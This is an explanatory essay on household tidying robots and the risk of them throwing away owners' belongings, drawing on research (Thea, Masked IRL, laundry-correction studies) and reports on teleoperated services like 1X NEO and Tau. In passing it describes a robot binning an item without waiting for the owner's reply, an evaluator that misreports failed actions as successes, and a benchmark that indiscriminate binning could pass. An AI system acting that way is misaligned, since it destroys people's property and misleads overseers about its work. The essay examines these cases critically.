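Thea can ask the user a question and wait for the answer, or send a message and carry on. Here the robot sent a message that it would discard the bottle, and dropped the bottle in the bin ten steps later without waiting for a reply. That is reasonable for an empty bottle, but if the item were a receipt, the owner could save it only by reading the message in time.

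In another demonstration, a user asked for a bottle of water, but the robot found only other drinks. It asked which one to bring, and the user chose orange juice. Bringing the wrong drink is easy to fix, so a system that asks about drinks should certainly ask before throwing away anything that might not be trash.

Thea's software enforces some rules and leaves others to the model. Before the robot's base moves, a program checks the distance to nearby obstacles, and the model can't skip this check. The tidying rules are only a text file that the model reads and weighs. The paper recommends enforcing any rule that the model must never be trusted to follow. By that standard, the software should also enforce limits on discarding, for instance by blocking the bin tool unless the owner has approved the object or it belongs to an approved class, such as empty bottles.

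After every grasp or drop, a second model evaluates from the camera images whether the action worked. For the bottle, it checked that the grippers were empty and that no bottle was lying outside the bin, so the result would have been the same if the owner had wanted to keep the bottle. In a test on 90 moments from robot runs, the evaluator was right 93.3% of the time. All six errors were failed or unfinished actions that it classified as successful.

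The evaluator lets the robot retry failed steps. The paper gives a formula for how much this helps:

probability that a step succeeds = p × α × (1 − r^k) / (1 − r)

r = p × (1 − α) + (1 − p) × α

Here p is the chance that one attempt works, α is the evaluator's accuracy, k is the largest number of attempts, and r is the chance that the evaluator triggers another attempt. If p is 0.8, a robot without retries completes both a grasp and a drop 64% of the time. If α is 0.93 and the robot can attempt each step up to five times, each step succeeds about 98% of the time, and both succeed about 96% of the time.

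Retries increase the robot's chance of completing an action just as much when the action is wrong. If the robot mistakenly decides to bin the receipt, handling errors alone would keep the receipt out of the bin more than a third of the time without retries, but only about 4% of the time with them.

The measured trials did not test those decisions. Thea had a higher success rate than five other systems at putting one object in a basket, putting every object on a table in a basket, and fetching an object from another table. Each system had 20 trials at each basket task and 15 at fetching, except one that skipped fetching because it could not follow spoken or written requests. A robot that swept everything on a desk into the bin could do well at the second basket task, because that task required it to move every object.

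### Learning an unstated limit from a demonstration

Written rules work for limits that the owner can put into words. People leave many others unsaid, such as not carrying coffee over a laptop. MIT AeroAstro's *LLMs help robots understand vague instructions and focus on key details* describes Masked Inverse Reinforcement Learning, or Masked IRL, which learns such limits from demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning works backward from what a person does to the preferences that would explain it. The method has four steps:

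1. A person moves the robot's arm through the task by hand.
2. A language model compares this movement with the shortest path and uses the difference to fill in the request. It might expand "stay close" to "stay close to the surface of the table".
3. Another language model marks each detail of the surroundings as relevant (1) or irrelevant (0).
4. An algorithm uses only the relevant details to plan new movements.

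A detour around the laptop is evidence of what the person cares about, like an unbroken vase in the middle of a room. The marking step keeps the robot from learning accidental lessons, such as that the person has to be leaning on the table.

Masked IRL identified unstated preferences up to 15% more often than comparable methods and used nearly five times less demonstration data. After 50 demonstrations, a real robot arm carried out three requests that had not appeared in its training. It moved a cup toward a person without hitting the person's computer, wiped a table while staying close to the surface, and handed over a bag of chips while keeping its distance.

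These requests are vague about how the robot should move, not about which objects it may move or discard. A detour around a receipt would teach the robot not to knock it off the desk, but not whether to keep it. The system has no cameras yet, although the researchers plan to add them. It also fills in the missing part of the request without asking the person. The robot could read the completed sentence aloud before moving, which would be an easy way to catch a wrong guess.

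### When the helper gets it wrong

Robots will still make mistakes, and they can learn from them only if people point them out. Barnard, Galvez Trigo and colleagues (2025), in *Human strategies for correcting 'human-robot' errors during a laundry sorting task*, studied how people do this. They told 42 participants they would work with a trainee robot, which was really a professional actor in mirrored sunglasses. Participants put 12 items of clothing in front of this "Laundrobot", one at a time, and told it which of four baskets to use. For 26 of them, the actor deliberately got six items wrong. The actor helped half of these participants recover the items, and the other half had to fetch them themselves.

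When Laundrobot made a mistake, many people repeated the instruction more loudly, added detail or pointed. When it threw a garment at one participant, the participant laughed and said, "I'm not a basket, this is a basket". Others apologized, apparently thinking that their instructions had caused the error.

Reactions to errors also faded. One participant laughed, leaned forward and smiled at the first error, but by the fourth only smiled and said "ok". Some people showed no visible reaction at all. A tidying robot therefore shouldn't treat silence as approval, especially if it uses Overman and Bayati's self-adjusting penalty, which depends on people reporting losses.

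One participant anticipated an error and said "No, not that one" before the garment fell. A pause over the bin would give people time to make this kind of objection.

The participants probably treated the human actor more politely than they would treat a machine. Every mistake was also easy to reverse. A screen showed the participants the right basket for each item, so they were passing on clear wishes. An owner who has never thought about where old receipts should go may not notice a mistake.

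Corrections also depend on who or what relays them to the robot. In *Pack It My Way*, Kotapati, Gao and Lin (2026) asked 12 people to direct a robot arm as it packed objects into a container, and compared two ways of relaying their instructions. In one, a human expert steered the arm remotely while the participant talked. In the other, a voice program turned a single spoken sentence into a position by matching key words to fixed commands, without using a language model.

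In each task, the robot put an object in a default position, and the participant corrected the placement. The researchers then rearranged the other objects, and the robot tried to apply the same correction to the new layout. The tasks were to protect a fragile object from a heavy one, to pack objects tightly or loosely, and to group related objects.

| Task | Did both go-betweens correct equally well? | New layout, after the expert's correction | New layout, after the voice program's correction |
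|---|---|---|---|
| Protection | Not established | No significant change | No significant change |
| Compactness | Yes | Better | Better |
| Grouping | Yes | No significant change | Worse |

Grouping probably dropped because the robot stored the correction as a direction and a distance, without recording that the two objects belong together. The study's grouping score is the placed object's distance from an unrelated object, divided by the sum of its distances from that object and from its partner. If the robot learns to put an object 5 cm to the right of its partner, and an unrelated object is 15 cm from that spot, the score is 0.75. If the unrelated object is later only 5 cm from that spot, the robot repeats the placement exactly but the score falls to 0.5. A robot told to keep a receipt with the kettle box should therefore remember that they belong together, not just where the receipt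 was lying.

Eight of the 12 participants found it equally easy to express their wishes to the human expert and the voice program. Five considered the expert more reliable, three the voice program, and four saw no difference. Kotapati and colleagues suggest keeping human experts for ambiguous or high-stakes cases and using voice programs for the rest.

This was an easy test of protection, because the objects all had the same shape and weight and the "fragile" one wasn't actually fragile. The researchers had also identified restricted objects and areas as a type of household preference, but they didn't test this type, which matters most to someone who wants a robot to leave a drawer alone.

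### Robots that customers can buy

Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works*, a review of robot capabilities, finds that robots are already used commercially to deliver food and move goods around warehouses, but not for most household tasks. It also warns that a robot that looks reliable in a demonstration may fail in ordinary use. The low real-room scores in *RobotAgentBench* are consistent with these findings.

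Companies can sell household robots before solving this problem if they supply a human operator. The best-known example is NEO, a humanoid robot from the Norwegian-American company 1X, which costs $20,000 to buy or $499 a month to rent. Fortune (2025) reported that NEO did no tasks autonomously in a test with a *Wall Street Journal* reporter. An owner who wanted it to vacuum or clean the bathroom would have to let a 1X employee with a virtual-reality headset control it and see through its cameras.

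The arrangement had not changed much a year later. In July, Mielnik expected NEO to arrive in American homes at the end of 2026, with operators steering it at first (*Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, 2026). The robot's hands can sense touch and control how hard they grip, but Vargas pointed out that it still needed reliable autonomy for everyday chores (*Home robots can already walk*, 2026). By October 1X was selling NEO, but a person in a headset was still operating it, according to Компьютерра (*Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом*, 2026).

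If the owner of such a robot says "clean the kitchen", the operator has to work out what that means. A person can usually tell an empty can from a full one and will recognize a Lego car as somebody's work. But an operator who has never met the owner is no more likely than a good model to know about the owner's plan to return a kettle. Yang and colleagues' survey suggests that owners who don't trust the operator may also feel they have little control.

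### A cleaning service with remote operators

Tau Robotics, a start-up in San Francisco, rents out its robots by the visit. *San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots* (ABC News, 2026) covered the service's launch in July, when chief executive Alex Koch said that current AI can't fully control a humanoid robot by itself. *Would you let a humanoid robot clean your home* (Min, 2026) reported that by early September Tau's robots had cleaned more than 50 apartments and condominiums, with a trained operator for each robot. By November Tau had completed a couple of hundred cleanings, according to a summary of an *MIT Technology Review* test in *Media Monitor* (Newsroom America, 2026).

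Tau at first charged $30 an hour for one robot. By November it was charging $60 for a weekly visit by two robots and $100 for a single visit, although *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning* (Maxam, 2026) still gave the price as $30 an hour in December.

Tau's operators make most of the decisions, but the robots are gradually doing more by themselves. In August, Koch told CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* that mostly humans were choosing where the robot should vacuum. By November, co-founder Cornelia Weinzierl said the robot could vacuum and mop without human help. It still copied a person's motions to make beds and fold laundry. Maxam reports that the operator decides when to let the robot work alone and when to take over.

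The robots have therefore become autonomous first in jobs that involve few decisions about belongings. Even vacuuming involves some, since an earring on a carpet can look much like dirt. Tau also says its robots clear clutter and take out rubbish, which both require someone to decide what the customer wants to keep. Since an operator controls each robot, the operator presumably makes that decision.

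### What Tau's customers can control

According to The Gadgeteer's *Tau's $30 Robot Cleaner Signs Away Your Home Footage* (2026), the robot stays out of bedrooms and bathrooms unless the customer agrees to include them. Customers can also put a room, a corner or a single piece of furniture, such as a glass cabinet, off limits. These limits are easy for an operator to follow, and they protect valuables without anyone having to explain their value. They don't help the operator decide what to keep when clearing a desk, because a receipt and a sweet wrapper are both inside the permitted area.

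The operator could ask about the receipt, but the customer would have trouble answering. Tau's robots have a speaker but no working microphone, so the operator can't hear a reply. The customer could nod or shake their head in front of the cameras, which is enough to answer "Is this rubbish?" but not to explain "Only the ones from before June". Leaving the microphones off protects privacy, and text messages would let customers explain more while keeping that protection.

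An adult has to be at home for the whole visit. Anyone present can stop it, but that forfeits the $30 unless Tau decides to refund it. A customer who sees the robot carrying a paper toward the bin may hesitate to end the visit over something probably worthless. A free way to tell the robot "put that down" would be more useful for small doubts, and it would give Tau a record of what the customer objected to.

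Cameras on the robot's head and wrists record the entire visit. Tau trains its AI on the footage, which it keeps indefinitely unless the customer asks the company to delete it. Ken Goldberg, who studies robotics at the University of California, Berkeley, told CBS News that the cameras could capture receipts and bills.

### Dripping taps and broken crockery

A human operator can also make mistakes or lose control of the robot. On the *MIT Technology Review* reporter's first visit, the robot struggled on the front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left early. Weinzierl said heat had shut down the operator's equipment. Tau did not charge for the visit and offered another. The second cleaning went better, but the robot left taps dripping and knocked items over.

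These side effects happened even with a person in charge who surely knew that taps should be off. Good judgement doesn't prevent damage if the robot's hands are clumsy or the operator sees the room only through its cameras. A tidying robot should therefore check the room before it leaves, as *IS-Bench* checks that the tap is off after use.

Koch told CBS News that if something goes badly wrong, the operator can put the robot into a safety mode in which it lies down on the floor. This protects people but doesn't recover anything the robot has already thrown away.

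The Gadgeteer's account of Tau's terms covers recording, access and cancellation, but not who pays for a broken vase or a lost document. Customers should find that out before they book, because they may be unable to insure against the loss themselves. *Convivir durante un año con un robot humanoide implica algunas «cuestiones prácticas»* (Alvy, 2026) describes a talk by the historian Emily Kate Genatowski, who lived with a humanoid robot for a year. The robot destroyed crockery, and no insurance company would cover it.

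All the losses in these accounts are things a robot broke, knocked over or left running. None of the accounts describes a robot throwing away something its owner wanted. This is only weak reassurance, because a missing receipt is much easier to overlook than a smashed plate, and because the numbers are small. Even if 200 cleanings had all passed without a wrongly discarded object, the true rate could be as high as about 1.5% of visits, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a household with weekly visits would lose about three objects every four years.

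### Crediting the operator or the model

Companies also choose what to publish. One of Tau's launch videos was sped up, and Goldberg told ABC News that viewers of such videos can't know whether someone has carefully arranged the room or is controlling the robot out of sight. The Gadgeteer reports that another company, Gatsby, said in May that it had completed a fully autonomous cleaning in San Francisco, at $150 a visit. Readers can't tell from one success how many attempts failed, or whether the home contained anything hard to classify.

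When a robot has a human operator, even an accurate record of success can be misleading about the model's judgement. If the robot clears a desk but leaves a receipt where it is, the model may have recognized the receipt, the operator may have recognized it, or the operator may habitually leave papers alone. The result is evidence of the model's judgement only in the first case. A similar problem arises with X Square Robot's service in China, where the robots reportedly work in homes alongside human cleaners, who could deal with any doubtful objects themselves.

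The question will become more important as Tau phases out its operators, which Koch expects to happen around 2028 or 2029. Koch says that the robots will first learn to imitate human performance and then to exceed it, but the operators they imitate don't know the household. The model may learn useful caution if operators leave every paper alone because they can't tell which ones matter, but it may learn to throw papers away if operators bin loose scraps to finish within the hour. The video would show a tidy desk either way, but not whether the customer later needed a receipt that had been thrown out.

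Tau could learn much more from its footage by linking it to customers' later feedback. For each discarded object, it could record whether the customer, the operator or the model made the decision, and whether the customer later objected. Before the operator handles an object, Tau could also log what the model would do with it, without letting the model move anything, so that the model's mistakes wouldn't affect customers' belongings. A few thousand of these predictions would show how often the model would have thrown away something that the operator kept.
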